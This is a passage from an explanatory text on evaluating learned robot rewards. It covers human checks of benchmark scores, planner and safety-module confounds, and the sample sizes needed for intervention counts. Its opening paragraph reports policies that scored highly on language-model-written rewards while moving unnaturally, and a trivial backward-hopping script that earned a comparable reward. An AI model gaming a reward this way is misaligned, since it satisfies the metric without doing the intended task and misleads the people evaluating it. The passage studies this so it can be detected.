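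Human judgement can also check the "true" rewards in benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that use a language model to write and revise rewards. Nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A simple script that made the robot hop backwards could earn a comparable reward. There were only two raters, both from the research team, and they agreed more closely on whether a robot had completed a task (a correlation of 0.83) than on whether it moved naturally (0.54).

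### What else affects a robot trial

A robot trial tests the whole system, not just the learned reward. The same reward map can produce different routes if the planner or the hand-set weight on reaching the goal changes. To isolate the effect of the reward, a team should test every learned reward with the same planner and settings, and include a simple hand-written reward as a baseline. Repeating the comparison with a second planner would show whether the ranking of the rewards depends on the planner.

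Safety modules hide differences between rewards. Suppose one reward leads the robot into 20 dangerous approaches per kilometre and another into 10, and a safety module prevents nine tenths of the resulting collisions. The team observes 2 collisions per kilometre with the first reward and 1 with the second. Logging every time the module takes over would recover most of the lost information.

Small counts are the other common problem. If a robot drives 200 m without an intervention, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is still 1.5 per 100 m. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 2 interventions per 100 m from 1, a team needs about 68 interventions in total, or roughly 2.3 km of driving with each reward. This assumes that interventions are independent, but a robot may fail at the same corner on every lap, so adding routes is more useful than adding laps. Alternating the rewards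 spreads changes in light and weather evenly between them, and hiding which one is running keeps the operator's expectations from influencing the count.
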